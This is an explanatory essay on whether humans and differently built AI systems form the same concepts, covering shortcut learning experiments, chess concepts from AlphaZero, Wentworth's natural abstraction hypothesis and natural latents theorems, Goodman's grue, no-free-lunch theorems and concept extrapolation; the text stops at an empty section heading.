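# Do humans and differently built AI systems learn the same concepts?

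## What a concept is and how two learners can differ

A concept is a way of grouping cases that a learner uses to predict, decide or communicate. A child who has the concept *dog* can pick out dogs she has never met, expects them to bark, and understands a warning about one. Artificial neural networks, the programs behind most current AI systems, also group cases. A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers called weights. Training gradually changes the weights until the results fit a set of examples, and nobody writes the groupings in by hand. People and networks learn with different machinery, from different data and for different ends, so they may group cases differently. This possibility matters to anyone who wants to instruct an AI system in human terms or learn from one that outplays human experts.

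Philosophers disagree about what concepts are, so Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, asks instead what concepts do. They let a learner sort things, for example by applying *metro* to the systems in Munich and London but not to most other things. They also let a learner do new things. A child who has learned addition can solve sums she has never seen. Learning comes in degrees, so the same child may add positive numbers well but struggle with negative ones. An observer can check both roles from the outside, in a child or a machine, without first deciding whether the machine understands anything.

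Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, define a concept more strictly, as a unit of knowledge that helps with some task and carries no irrelevant detail. They test for one by passing it on to another learner. The wider definition suits a comparison of learners better, because the comparison should include groupings that a network uses but could never pass on, and these would fail their test.

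### One game, two ontologies

An ontology is the whole set of concepts a learner uses to describe the world. Two learners can behave alike and still have different ontologies. For example, one program might add numbers to play a game in which players take turns claiming a number from 1 to 9, and the first to hold three numbers that sum to 15 wins. Another program might look for lines on a three-by-three grid to play noughts and crosses. These games are equivalent. If the grid has 2, 7, 6 in the top row, 9, 5, 1 in the middle and 4, 3, 8 at the bottom, every line of three sums to 15, and no other three numbers do. With a referee to translate the moves, the two programs can play each other indefinitely, and their moves will not show that one is adding and the other is looking for lines.

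Some concepts are simple for both learners. The even numbers, for example, are the corners of the grid. But "three numbers that sum to 16" becomes eight scattered triples of cells on the grid, which the grid player would have to memorise as a list. This is a concept mismatch, where one learner's concept has no equally simple counterpart in the other. If the rules changed so that 16 won, the adding program would need one small adjustment, while the grid player would need to start almost from scratch.

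The programs also differ in their representations, the internal states (usually lists of numbers) by which networks encode inputs. For part of a model to represent a concept, Freiesleben requires that it become active when the model processes an instance of the concept, and that removing or altering it change what the model can do with the concept. A unit that becomes active for pictures of wheels fails the second condition if the network recognises wheels just as well without it.

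Architecture is a learner's fixed design, as opposed to what it learns. In a brain it is the wiring, and in a network it is the number of units, their layers and the connections between them. Convolutional networks, a design for images, connect only neighbouring units. Transformers, the design behind chatbots, use a mechanism called attention to draw on context.

Architecture contributes to a learner's inductive bias, which is whatever makes it prefer one generalisation over others that fit its data equally well. Freiesleben applies the term to the architecture and the starting weights. Earlier training can have the same effect, so the term covers it here too. Every learner needs an inductive bias because a finite set of examples never determines how to treat a new case.

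### Red rectangles and blue circles

Suppose that in training every rectangle is red and every circle is blue, and the learner has to sort them into two groups. Sorting by colour and sorting by shape both earn a perfect score. Only a blue rectangle or a red circle would distinguish the two rules, and the training data contain neither, so how the learner sorts a blue rectangle depends on its inductive bias.

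In 2022 a student in an AI safety training programme tried this informally on a small convolutional network, teaching it shapes first to see whether it would keep using them. One version learned to sort white shapes perfectly and then trained on red rectangles and blue circles. Afterwards it scored 0.0% on blue rectangles and red circles, meaning it sorted every one by colour, and its accuracy on white shapes had fallen to chance. Another version started with shapes of random colour and did much better at first. The table shows its accuracy during further training on red rectangles and blue circles (the counts are presumably training steps).

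| Further training | Red rectangles and blue circles | Blue rectangles and red circles | Shapes of random colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9% | 99.6% | 99.7% |
| 250 | 100% | 95.1% | 99.5% |
| 500 | 100% | 89.9% | 99.4% |
| 1,000 | 99.9% | 74.8% | 99.4% |
| 2,000 | 100% | 69.8% | 99.1% |

The last column shows that the network could still sort by shape almost without error when the colours were random, so it had not lost the concept. But it had started to let colour override shape when red or blue indicated the opposite answer. This was a quick test with no repeated runs, so it is better as an illustration than as evidence.

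Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, had already run a controlled version. They built training sets in which colour, shape, size and orientation all predicted the right label equally well, then tested networks on images that mixed the cues. They used three quite different architectures and trained each ten times from different random weights. All three relied on colour, and their accuracy was near 100% when colour defined the right answer. Two of them matched the shape labels a third of the time, which is the chance rate for a learner that looks only at colour when there are three classes. The third, a deep convolutional network, also made slight use of size, shape and orientation. When the researchers removed colour as a cue, the networks relied on size instead.

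Since the architectures agreed, Scimeca and colleagues look for the cause in the cues, and argue that training favours the cue with the simplest description. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) argues instead that networks first learn the features that vary most in the raw data. In its test set of handwritten digits, mostly red in one class and mostly green in the other, the colour split accounted for 25.43% of the variation between images. The two accounts seem compatible. A network can read colour almost directly from the pixels, whereas for shape it has to find edges and combine them.

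In *Cognitive Psychology for Deep Neural Networks*, Ritter, Barrett and Santoro (2017) tested networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and found that, like people, they grouped objects by shape rather than colour. The strength of this preference varied a great deal between networks that differed only in their random seed.

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, rewarded agents for reaching one object in a maze, such as a red cross, and then had them choose between pairs of objects. Among the twelve agents trained on a single goal, shape tended to influence the choice more than colour, though the cross had the most influence and black the least. Another 96 agents trained on a second goal after the first, and they still preferred features of the old goal even when the new goal lacked them. Earlier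 learning can therefore persist, which fits the last column of the student's table better than it fits the white-shapes version, where earlier learning vanished.

People have biases too. According to *Dynamic Field Theory of Executive Function*, English-speaking children as young as two tend to extend a new name to things of the same shape, and the children in that study matched objects more accurately by shape than by colour at 54 months. A red rectangle is as much an example of "red" as of "rectangle", but "rectangle" seems like the correct lesson to people because they share the bias towards shape.

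### Native and learnable concepts

A learner forms a native concept in its ordinary training, without anyone teaching it the concept. It can acquire a learnable concept from a practical amount of teaching. In Scimeca and colleagues' experiment, sorting by colour was native to the networks. The same kinds of network also learned to sort by a cue they had neglected when the researchers gave them examples with every combination of cues and labels that followed the neglected one, so sorting by those cues was learnable. A learner's failure to form a concept is therefore weak evidence that it cannot do so.

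The word "practical" matters in this definition. Freiesleben notes that a large enough network can approximate any continuous function, but this means only that suitable weights exist, and training still has to find them.

*Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) defines a machine concept as a property whose value for any input is determined by some function of the machine. The property can be familiar, such as "the machine refuses to answer", or unfamiliar, such as "neuron 1383 fires". To test whether a person has learned the concept, the paper proposes showing her new inputs and comparing her answers with the machine's. In the red rectangles example, a person who sorts by shape will perfectly predict a machine that sorts by colour until a blue rectangle appears, so the test can distinguish the two concepts only if the new inputs include such a case.

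We can draw two overlapping circles, one for the concepts people can learn and one for those a given machine can learn. Schut and colleagues draw a similar picture, but theirs shows what each side already *knows*. They extracted chess concepts from AlphaZero, a program that learned the game by playing against itself, and selected those that contained something absent from human games. Four grandmasters studied examples and then got better at finding AlphaZero's moves. So although only the machine knew these concepts at first, they belong, at least in part, in the overlap between what people and the machine can learn.

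The overlap between the two circles also includes ordinary concepts such as addition. It grows and shrinks as people gain and lose concepts. Nobody had the concept *smartphone* a hundred years ago, and people have probably lost rich hunting concepts that their ancestors used.

Medical images supply the best candidates for concepts that only machines learn. In *Reading Race* (2021), standard networks learned to predict patients' self-reported race from medical images, even cropped and degraded ones, which clinical experts could not do. People already have the category of race, but they don't know the visual pattern that goes with it in these images. Networks can also tell a person's sex from a photograph of the retina, scoring 0.97 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking* describes the features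 behind this as elusive, even with maps of the image areas that most influence the network.

In both examples, the networks learned from labels that people supplied, so the results show what a machine can learn, not which concepts it forms without such labels. People can also now describe part of the retinal pattern. *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters* reports that researchers reached 0.779 in young adults by combining features that people can name and measure, such as the course of the blood vessels and the shape of the optic disc. The populations differ, so the gap between 0.779 and 0.97 is only a rough measure of what those features miss.

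Candidates for concepts that only people can learn are harder to find. One is the felt difference between a tickle and an itch, which depends on having a body. But a language model can sort written descriptions of the two, and the definition used here requires only sorting and predicting, so the example works only under a stricter definition. It is far easier to show that a particular machine lacks a native concept. The researcher who studied the coloured shapes also trained a small network on pictures of clothing, and it lacked a native concept of a medium-length sleeve. In its images halfway between long and short sleeves, the long sleeves faded into the body of the shirt while short ones appeared.

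Some groupings fall outside both circles because neither people nor networks can learn them. Suppose a coin toss assigns every possible photograph to heap A or heap B. A network can memorise the results for the photographs in its training set, but neither it nor a person can do better than chance on a new one. Less artificial examples are always provisional. The student's small networks, for instance, failed to tell the output of two random-number generators apart, but a better method may well succeed.

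Freiesleben concludes that networks probably learn some human concepts and some non-human ones. He counts a concept as human if at least one person uses it and can communicate about it, so his claim is about concepts in use now, not about which concepts people or networks could learn.

### Three questions and three possible causes

Whether people and AI systems learn the same concepts is several questions with different answers: whether different learners form the same concepts unprompted, whether one can learn the other's and how difficult that is, and what they need in order to communicate. For the new chess concepts, the answer to the first question seems to be no, and the answer to the second is a partial yes. The number player and the grid player communicate well about moves without sharing an ontology, and would have trouble only if somebody changed the rules. The difficulty of learning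 a concept must be measured separately, and one proposed measure is description length, the number of bits a given learner needs to spell the concept out.

Even if humans can learn only certain concepts, that doesn't imply that an AI will form only those. Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights to reduce its errors or raise its reward, regardless of whether a person could understand the result. If a network's native concepts are mostly ones humans can learn, something other than the limit on human learning must explain it.

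Different learners may share concepts because the world contains groupings so useful for prediction that any capable learner finds them. Natural latents are an attempt to make this idea precise. If it is right, AlphaZero, which saw no human games, should still have learned many human chess concepts. The overlap might instead come from similar architectures and biases, which make learners generalise alike. In that case, it should shrink as designs diverge. A third possible cause is language data. People have already sorted the world into words, and a system trained on their writing learns those categories along with the facts, so systems without such data would have noticeably stranger concepts.

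These causes can operate together, and they are hard to separate in a chatbot. It learns about the same world as people do, largely from what people have written about it, so either cause could explain a concept it shares with them.

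## The view that the world fixes the concepts

John Wentworth, an independent researcher in AI alignment, thinks the concepts a capable learner ends up with depend mainly on the world. He calls this the natural abstraction hypothesis. An abstraction is a summary of some part of the world that leaves out most of the detail but keeps what a learner needs to make predictions. Temperature, for example, is an abstraction of a gas that leaves out the motion of each molecule.

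In the podcast interview *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (AXRP, 2022), Wentworth divides the natural abstraction hypothesis into three claims. The first is that the physical world has a broad class of abstractions that many different kinds of mind will find. The second is that people mostly use abstractions from this class. The third is that these abstractions mostly consist of information that is still relevant far from its source.

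Philosophers have long debated whether some categories, called natural kinds, follow the structure of the world rather than human convention. *Natural Abstractions* (Chan, Lang and Jenner, 2023) compares the natural abstraction hypothesis to the view that natural kinds exist. The hypothesis is broader than some versions of that view, because man-made things such as cars can also be natural abstractions.

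### Most details don't travel

Chan, Lang and Jenner use the example of a mouse fleeing from a cat to explain why learners with different aims might keep the same few facts. The mouse benefits a lot from tracking the cat's position and direction, but not from tracking each of its hairs, because the effects of a single hair vanish in noise before they reach the mouse. An owl that wanted to avoid the cat, or a dog that wanted to chase it, would also care about its position and direction.

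Chaos is one reason details get lost. When billiard balls collide, any error in an observer's estimate of a ball's direction roughly doubles. After thirty collisions, an error of a billionth of a degree grows to about one degree, and the observer soon can't tell where the balls are. But if the balls lose no energy when they bounce, an observer who knew their total energy at the start still knows it.

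Wentworth's telephone theorem generalises this. It concerns a chain of variables in which each depends only on the one before it, like people passing on a message. Information about the first variable can't increase along the chain or fall below zero, so it has to level off. What remains is the information the chain passes on almost perfectly, since anything that leaks a little at every step eventually disappears. If each step loses 1% of a signal, less than 1% of it is left after 500 steps.

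Information that travels well tends to be available in many places. For example, an observer can work out how fast a gear is turning by measuring the motion of any small patch of it and the patch's distance from the axle. The exact motion of one atom can't be recovered from other parts of the gear in this way. So two observers who look at different patches will agree about the gear's speed but won't know much about how the atoms in each other's patches are moving.

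The strongest argument for this view starts from the fact that every learner is far smaller than the world, so it has to ignore nearly everything. Most learners need to predict things at some distance, in space or time, from what they have observed. Only a few summaries of what they have observed help with that, and they are the same for every learner. A learner that ignores them will predict badly or waste effort on details that don't matter.

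Wentworth's evidence that human concepts are mostly of this kind includes how quickly people learn words. A baby can learn *apple* from one or two examples. Wentworth estimates that a learner that considered every possible way of sorting pictures would need about 2 to the power of a million examples, so the baby must already favour a small number of groupings. That seems right, and fast word learning is good evidence that people favour the same groupings. But it isn't good evidence that those groupings come from the world, because they could come from the baby instead. For example, adults share the baby's bias towards shape, and will have coined words that suit it.

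### Alice, Bob and a biased coin

Two models can make the same predictions but work differently inside, as the number player and the grid player do. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) ask when one learner can still be sure that its concepts will translate into another's. Their answer concerns latent variables, the unobserved quantities in a model that explain the observed data.

They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who both observe two things, X₁ and X₂, such as readings from opposite ends of a room. Alice and Bob agree on the probability of every combination of readings, but they may explain the readings with different latent variables. Each explanation has to account fully for the connection between X₁ and X₂. Alice wants to know whether her latent variable is a function of Bob's, meaning that its value can be worked out from the value of his. She wants this to hold whatever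 latent variable Bob uses.

The answer depends on two properties.

**Mediation.** A latent variable Λ mediates between X₁ and X₂ if they are independent once we know its value:

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ)

In other words, someone who already knows Λ learns nothing new about X₂ by looking at X₁.

**Redundancy.** A latent variable is redundant if we can work out its value from X₁ alone and also from X₂ alone. For example, if X₁ and X₂ are two small patches of a picture of a red bicycle, we can tell from either patch that the bicycle is red. Redundancy can also be approximate, in which case we measure, in bits, how much uncertainty about the latent variable remains after looking at only one of the observations. One bit is the uncertainty about the toss of a fair coin.

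A natural latent is a latent variable with both properties.

The first theorem is that a mediating latent variable determines any redundant one. Suppose Bob's latent variable mediates and Alice's is redundant. Once the value of Bob's is fixed, X₁ and X₂ are independent. But the value of Alice's can be worked out from either X₁ or X₂ alone. If that value could still vary, X₁ and X₂ would have to vary together to give the same value, and then they wouldn't be independent. So Bob's latent variable determines Alice's.

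If Alice's latent variable is a natural latent, her guarantee holds, because Bob's is a mediator by assumption. A natural latent is also the smallest mediator, since every other mediator contains at least as much information. It is the largest redundant variable too because, as a mediator, it determines every other redundant variable. If Alice and Bob both use natural latents for X₁ and X₂, each latent determines the other, so the two carry the same information under different labels.

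The second theorem is that only a natural latent gives Alice this guarantee. In the proof, Bob is allowed to use X₁ itself as his latent variable. X₁ counts as a mediator because once we know X₁, nothing in it is left to vary with X₂. Alice's latent variable must therefore be a function of X₁. Bob could equally have chosen X₂, so her latent variable must also be a function of X₂. It therefore satisfies redundancy, and it was already a mediator, so it is a natural latent.

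Both results still hold approximately when their conditions are only approximately met. The uncertainty about Alice's latent variable given Bob's is at most the mediation error plus twice the redundancy error. Wentworth and Lorell illustrate the first theorem with Carol, who has a biased coin. Its chance of landing heads could be anything from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. Carol flips it 1,000 times and notes the median, which here means the side that came up more often. Then she does the same with another 1,000 flips.

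The coin's bias mediates between the two batches with zero mediation error, because the flips have nothing in common except the coin. The majority side in the first batch is nearly redundant, because the first batch determines it and the second batch usually has the same majority. The two batches are likely to have different majorities only when the coin is close to fair.

With 1,000 flips, Carol can estimate the bias to within roughly 0.03. The majority side is therefore in real doubt only if the bias lies within about 0.03 of one half, which has a probability of about 6%. In those cases there is about one bit of uncertainty, so the average uncertainty is about 0.06 bits. The exact calculation gives 0.058 bits, compared with a full bit before Carol flips the coin. The theorem therefore guarantees that the bias determines the majority side to within 0 + 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits.

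This bound is looser than it needs to be because it counts a single error twice. The second batch provides information about the first only through the coin's bias. Knowing the bias must therefore be at least as informative about the first batch as seeing the second, so the uncertainty can't exceed 0.058 bits.

The majority side isn't a natural latent, though, because batches with 510 and 990 heads have the same majority but lead to very different predictions about the next batch. The table compares the majority side with two other candidates.

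| Latent variable | Makes the batches independent? | Recoverable from either batch alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Majority side in the first batch | No | Nearly always |
| Full record of the first batch | Yes | No, only from the first |
| The coin's bias | Yes | Approximately |

The bias comes closest to having both properties. Temperature is a more familiar example. In a sealed container of gas at equilibrium, two distant chunks that each contain a great many molecules give almost the same estimate of the temperature, so temperature is redundant. Chaos scrambles the motion of the molecules, so once we know the temperature, the exact state of one chunk gives us almost no further information about the other. If Bob has never heard of temperature but can explain everything the two chunks have in common, his explanation must contain the temperature in some form.

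It doesn't follow that Bob will form a concept of temperature. Wentworth and Lorell offer an intuition for why he might. A learner that can carry only limited information from its observations to its predictions has a reason to keep only the smallest mediator. A learner that can't rely on any single input has a reason to track information that many inputs share. A natural latent meets both needs, so training might well favour it. This is plausible, but the theorems don't cover it, and it is the part of the argument that matters most for native concepts.

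### What the guarantee requires

The theorems apply only if Alice and Bob already make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂. This excludes many of the cases that make people curious about machine concepts, such as AlphaZero's chess and the retinal photographs. The theorems guarantee nothing in those cases until people can predict as well as the machine. However, Alice and Bob may disagree about other observations, so the theorems could still apply to everyday objects about which people and a machine make equally good predictions.

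They must also agree on how to divide what they observe into X₁ and X₂. Chan, Lang and Jenner had objected that Wentworth's earlier definitions depended on the choice of variables in a similar way. He replied that the world suggests a division, because physical influences spread from place to place. It therefore makes sense to treat each small region as a unit, and it would be odd to use variables that each mix the states of five distant regions. The critics weren't convinced, because it is also quite reasonable to describe a cloud of particles by its centre of mass and each particle's position relative to it, even though the centre of mass depends on every particle.

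Wentworth's reply seems strongest for eyes and cameras, which both receive the world in patches. It is less clear what would count as a region for a system that learns from text, although separate passages about the same thing might.

Natural latents don't always exist, as Wentworth and Lorell accept. An exact one requires a fact that follows with certainty from X₁ and also from X₂, and that accounts for all the dependence between them. The heights and weights of adults have no exact natural latent. They are related, but no fact that follows with certainty from a person's height alone, and also from her weight alone, would explain the relation. Wentworth and Lorell expect the interesting natural latents to be approximate.

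Nobody has shown that most human concepts pass even the approximate test. It is easier to believe that *tree* passes than that *justice* does. What people count as just probably depends on their social instincts and history as well as the situations they judge, so a learner that observed only the situations might summarise them differently.

The necessity result is also limited because it relies on the possibility that Bob uses a raw observation as his latent variable, which a learner with limited memory would be unlikely to do. If we could rule out such choices, more of Alice's concepts might be guaranteed to translate. So a concept that isn't a natural latent lacks a guarantee, but it may still translate well in practice.

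Even with a guaranteed translation, Alice and Bob may have different concepts. If Bob's latent variable is a complete record of one chunk of gas, it determines the temperature, but Bob may never have singled out temperature. Similarly, the grid determines which triples sum to 16, but the grid player has no simple concept of those triples. The guarantee also leaves open how much computation the translation takes.

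In the AXRP interview, Wentworth said that his framework didn't handle mathematical concepts such as groups and fields, two basic structures in algebra, although they seemed very natural to him. The framework depends on probabilities, and it is hard to say what it would mean for two parts of a mathematical fact to be independent. He expected the theory to extend to such cases once somebody found the right language for it. Until then, it leaves out concepts like addition, which are among those that any intelligent learner seems most likely to have.

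The worked examples are also much simpler than *dog* or *chair*. A single number describes everything that matters about Carol's coin, and physicists knew that temperature was important long before anyone called it a natural latent. In a discussion of *natural latents*, one commenter objects that the theory starts from the human belief that dogs are things and works backwards. Thermodynamics, by contrast, started from the observation that heat moves things and arrived at its concepts later. The objection doesn't affect the theorems, which don't assume any human concept, but it does apply to the claim that human concepts are mostly natural latents, as long as the evidence consists of human concepts chosen because they seemed to fit.

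### Which pieces count as concepts?

Suppose one learner describes a gear by its speed and its temperature, and another uses the sum and the difference of these two numbers. Each can work out the other's numbers, so the two descriptions contain the same information. If one pair is a natural latent, so is the other. But a person would find the second learner's concepts strange. The theorems establish which information the learners share, but not how each learner divides it into concepts.

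Wentworth's hypothesis also claims, as Chan, Lang and Jenner explain it, that capable learners draw on a roughly discrete set of abstractions, which contains speed and temperature but not arbitrary mixtures of them. Similarly, if a scatter plot has six clumps of points, one method might find all six, and another might merge them into three columns or two rows. The edges of the groups will differ slightly from method to method, but there won't be a smooth range of groupings between six and two. Gaps between concepts help people communicate, because if concepts varied continuously, someone who had heard a word a few times couldn't tell which of countless similar concepts it stood for.

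In 2023 the critics objected that Wentworth's results didn't address how a learner encodes its abstractions. He agreed and said this had become his main work. They also objected that the telephone theorem describes an infinite chain, while real learners deal with finite ones. He accepted this too, and later admitted that the finite case had turned out harder than he expected. The 2025 theorems partly resolve this second objection, since they need only two observations and bound the error.

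Wentworth also tried to prove that the information that survives at a distance takes the form of a mathematically convenient family of probability distributions, one that includes the bell curve. His proof was wrong, and he told the critics there was an 80% chance that the statement itself was false. The 2025 proofs don't depend on that statement. The critics were also worried that no major experiment had been done almost two years after he announced a project to test the hypothesis. His own experiments at that stage were fairly simple checks on networks that read handwritten digits.

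Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation (2025) is a newer attempt to explain how information divides into concepts. Abram Demski's review, *Condensation* (2025), compares its goals and methods to those of Wentworth's research. Eisenstat's theory builds on Claude Shannon's information theory, which deals with how to encode information when all of it must be included. The shortest code may be very inconvenient for someone who wants to know only one thing. *Condensation and Relevance*, a follow-up to the review, contrasts compression, which mixes all the information together, with condensation, which also saves space but sorts the information into separate pieces. A learner can then answer a typical question by looking up only a few of them.

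This suggests a reason to prefer speed and temperature to their sum and difference. You need only the temperature to predict whether the gear will burn your hand, and only the speed and current position to predict when it will complete its next turn. A learner that stored the sum and difference would need both numbers for either prediction.

According to *elementary condensation*, an introduction to the theory, Eisenstat's main claim is roughly that there is a correct answer to which concepts a dataset contains, and that any two agents who divide the data up well enough will agree on it. If this holds for realistic data, it would support a stronger kind of agreement than the theorems about Alice and Bob do. But the best way to store information seems to depend on the questions a learner expects. For example, a learner that only ever needed the sum of speed and temperature would have good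 reason to store the sum.

### One right set or a limited menu?

In the strict version of the hypothesis, each part of the world has a single natural set of concepts, and all capable learners converge on it. In a looser version, the world limits which concepts are useful, and a learner's tools and needs determine which of those it learns.

Human history fits the looser version better. Traditional Pacific navigators found their way between two islands by picturing a third and following how its position shifted against the stars. The third island sometimes didn't exist, so it can't have been a refuge in case of trouble, as some Western anthropologists thought. Navigators who used charts had great difficulty understanding those who didn't, even though both groups had human brains and sailed the same kind of sea.

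Wentworth's own discussion of whales in the AXRP interview supports this. Asked whether people had chosen the wrong concept when they called whales fish, he answered that whales are on the edge of both the fish and mammal clusters. Someone studying body shape will learn more by comparing whales with fish, while someone studying genes or metabolism will learn more by comparing them with mammals. Both groupings are real, and which is more useful depends on the purpose.

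On the looser version, two learners might have quite different sets of natural abstractions. Chan, Lang and Jenner therefore list a separate claim about the concepts a learner can acquire, beyond those it already has. They propose that general learners can acquire any natural abstraction once it becomes relevant to them, unless it is too complex for them to hold. For example, someone who has never seen snow doesn't have the concept, but will learn it from very few examples. If the claim is true, people could probably learn most of an AI system's concepts.

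*Abstractions are not Natural*, an essay against the hypothesis, argues that when learners do converge, it is almost always because they are similar in some way. A system with a black-and-white camera won't form the concept *blue*. Somebody who has never come across a laptop won't have the concept *laptop*, and a tarantula won't understand *Bulgaria* however much it is taught. Defenders can explain each of these cases by a difference in the learners' senses, surroundings or capacity. But if the hypothesis applies only to learners that match in all these respects, it comes close to the trivial claim that identical learners form identical concepts.

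One of the essay's examples is a thought experiment about goals. A player moves a cursor around a board of 6 by 6 pixels and can flip the pixel under it between black and white. One system scores points for black pixels in the top half and white pixels in the bottom half. Another scores points for white pixels around the rim and black pixels in the 4 by 4 square in the middle. Both have to keep their programs short, so neither can store a separate instruction for each pixel. The first will probably form the concepts *top half* and *bottom half*, and the second *rim* and *middle*. They see the same board in the same way and have the same constraints, but their different goals lead them to different concepts. It is hard to see how the experiment could turn out otherwise.

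Natural latents don't help with this example. The board starts in a random state, and if its pixels are independent, there is no connection between them for a latent variable to explain. *Top half* is useful only because of the score. One commenter pointed out that this changes if both systems play on the same board. The first player then needs the concepts *rim* and *middle* to predict what the second will do, because the second player's goals depend on them. Similarly, an AI system that has to deal with people can't predict them well without some grasp of what they care about.

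A longer reply in defence of the hypothesis concedes less than the essay predicts. It accepts that learners need mostly the same environment to converge, but argues that they don't need the same senses or similar goals or constraints. Learners with very different senses will have to be more capable before they converge. People can't see radio waves or ultraviolet light, for example, but both became useful concepts as science advanced. According to the reply, a failure to converge across different goals would be one of the clearest refutations of the hypothesis.

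This version applies only if the goals and constraints push learners towards general abilities and the learners actually acquire them. A weak or narrow learner will use only some of the available concepts. A highly capable one could in principle do without them, perhaps by simulating every particle, but this would take vastly more computation or data. The pixel players are about as narrow as learners can be, so their disagreement doesn't refute this version. The networks that sorted shapes by colour don't refute it either, since they had one small task and had never seen a blue rectangle.

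The condition makes the hypothesis more plausible but harder to test. If two systems disagree, a defender can always say that one of them wasn't general enough. The essay suggests making the claim more precise by measuring how much learners' concepts change as their goals change. If small differences in goals led to small differences in concepts, and only extremely unusual goals produced alien ones, some concepts would be natural in a clear sense. The essay reports finding no study that did this. Such a study would also have to vary the learners' senses and constraints, because two learners with the same build might agree for reasons unrelated to the world.

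## The view that the learner's build fixes the concepts

Some philosophers and AI researchers think that a learner's build, more than the world, determines which concepts it forms. A person's build includes eyes that respond to a narrow band of light, a body that gets hungry, and a brain that evolved for life among other people. A network's build includes its layers, its starting weights and the score that training increases. If these philosophers and researchers are right, two learners could live in the same world, predict it equally well and still form different concepts.

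### Green and grue

The philosopher Nelson Goodman gave the classic argument that data alone never determine a concept. In *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), he invented the word *grue*. With the date updated, a thing is grue if someone examines it before 1 January 2030 and it is green, or if nobody does and it is blue.

Every emerald examined so far has been green. Every one has also been grue, which means green if first examined before 2030 and blue otherwise. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" therefore fit the evidence equally well, but an emerald dug up in 2031 will be green on the first hypothesis and blue on the second.

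More emeralds won't settle the matter before the deadline. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, shows why:

P(green | data) / P(grue | data) = P(green) / P(grue) × P(data | green) / P(data | grue)

Both hypotheses predict every colour seen so far, so the last fraction is 1. A learner that began by thinking "green" a thousand times more likely than "grue", or the reverse, will still think so after seeing a million emeralds.

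The definition of *grue* mentions a date only because it is written in terms of *green* and *blue*. Goodman showed this by adding a second word, *bleen*, for things that are blue if first examined before 2030 and green otherwise. Someone who grew up with *grue* and *bleen* would have to define *green* as "grue if first examined before 2030, and otherwise bleen", so the date in the definition of *grue* doesn't show that it is the more complicated word.

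A better reply is that a machine that sorts green stones from blue ones needs a light sensor, while one that sorts grue stones from bleen ones also needs a clock, whatever language its builder speaks. A network that receives only photographs of stones, with no clue to the date, can't sort by grue. This seems to explain why nobody has found a learner that uses the concept.

Goodman's main point still holds, though, because the reply relies on what is inside the learner as well as on the emeralds. The reply also doesn't help when both rules are easy to follow. Sorting red rectangles and blue circles by colour is no stranger than sorting them by shape, yet the small networks and people followed different rules.

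### Averaging over every possible world

The no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert proved in the 1990s, extend this point to every learner. If ten emeralds remain in the ground and each could be green or blue, there are 1,024 possible combinations, and each emerald is green in half of them. If all the combinations count equally, someone who predicts "all green" will get five emeralds right on average, as will someone who predicts "all blue" or tosses a coin for each stone. Past emeralds don't help, because all 1,024 combinations are compatible with them.

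Wolpert showed that all learners make equally many errors on new cases, averaged over every possible way of labelling those cases. A learner that beats another under some labellings must therefore lose to it under others. So any learner that does well in our world does so because its inductive bias happens to suit that world.

The theorems don't show that all ways of generalising work equally well in practice, because they give all possible worlds equal weight, and nearly all of those worlds are disordered. Only 22 of the 1,024 combinations, for example, have nine or more emeralds of the same colour. Our world isn't a random pick from this set. Children and networks do far better than chance on cases they have never seen, which would take extraordinary luck in a typical one of those worlds.

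The theorems leave two possibilities open. Perhaps only one kind of bias suits our world, in which case evolution and training might both find it, and people and networks would end up with similar concepts. Or many biases may suit it about equally well.

A commenter on Kaj Sotala's *Concept Safety* (2015), a series of essays on whether AI systems will share human concepts, gave a more practical reason to expect differences. Even if real problems follow fairly simple rules, no learner can search through every simple rule, so it must use a restricted kind of model that will be weak in some cases. People and networks have different restrictions, so they probably have different weak spots, though we can't infer from this how large the differences are.

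### Concepts as tools

When Sotala (2019) collected the essays, he described concepts and ontologies as tools for achieving our values. He starts from reinforcement learning, in which a learner tries actions and receives rewards. A state's reward is what the learner gets for being in it, and its value is the total reward the learner can expect from there on. For example, a state with no reward of its own has a value of 5 if a single step leads to a reward of 5, ignoring any discount for delay.

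He expects a learner to group states by what it can get from them. If a clearing and a thicket are both a short walk from the same stream, a thirsty animal benefits from treating them alike, even though they look different and it gains nothing from standing in either. An animal that got all its water from leaves would have no reason to group the two.

Sotala's example from AI is a network that DeepMind trained to play Atari video games. It reached human level or better on 29 of 49 games. DeepMind's researchers mapped how the network represented moments in *Space Invaders*, where the player shoots at rows of descending aliens. Moments with similar values lay close together even when the screens looked different, and similar-looking screens lay apart when their values differed. One reader wondered whether the network had concepts such as *ship* and *bullet*, since a person could quickly adapt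 if the ship moved to the top of the screen and fired downwards.

The map is weaker evidence than it looks because it shows only the network's last layer before the output. The output is an estimate of value, so we would expect that layer to group screens by value. Earlier layers might group screens by content.

Sotala himself doubts that rewards explain all human concepts. People also build models of their surroundings without any obvious reward, and curiosity drives them to find concepts that summarise what they have seen. Small children confuse the volume of a liquid with its height in the glass, but learn to separate the two at about five, whether or not anyone rewards them for it. So learners with different needs could still share many concepts. Needs should matter most for concepts useful only for a particular goal, such as *top half* and *rim* for the two pixel players.

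Needs also influence how a learner extends an old concept to a new situation. Before aeroplanes, people could own land without deciding how far up their property went. "Everything above my field" and "everything above my field up to a certain height" gave the same answer in nearly every dispute. Once planes arrived, the two definitions gave different answers, much as *green* and *grue* would in 2030. Courts and legislators chose the limited version. Sotala guesses that they weighed things people already cared about: a high flight does the landowner little harm, and flying would be impractical if pilots needed permission from everyone below. A learner that cared about other things could have extended the same concept differently.

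The mathematician Stuart Armstrong calls this problem concept extrapolation. AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022) uses the example of what should happen to the concept *mass* when a learner discovers special relativity. Two learners can agree on a concept for years and disagree only when one of them learns something new about the world.

### Copying the way people form concepts

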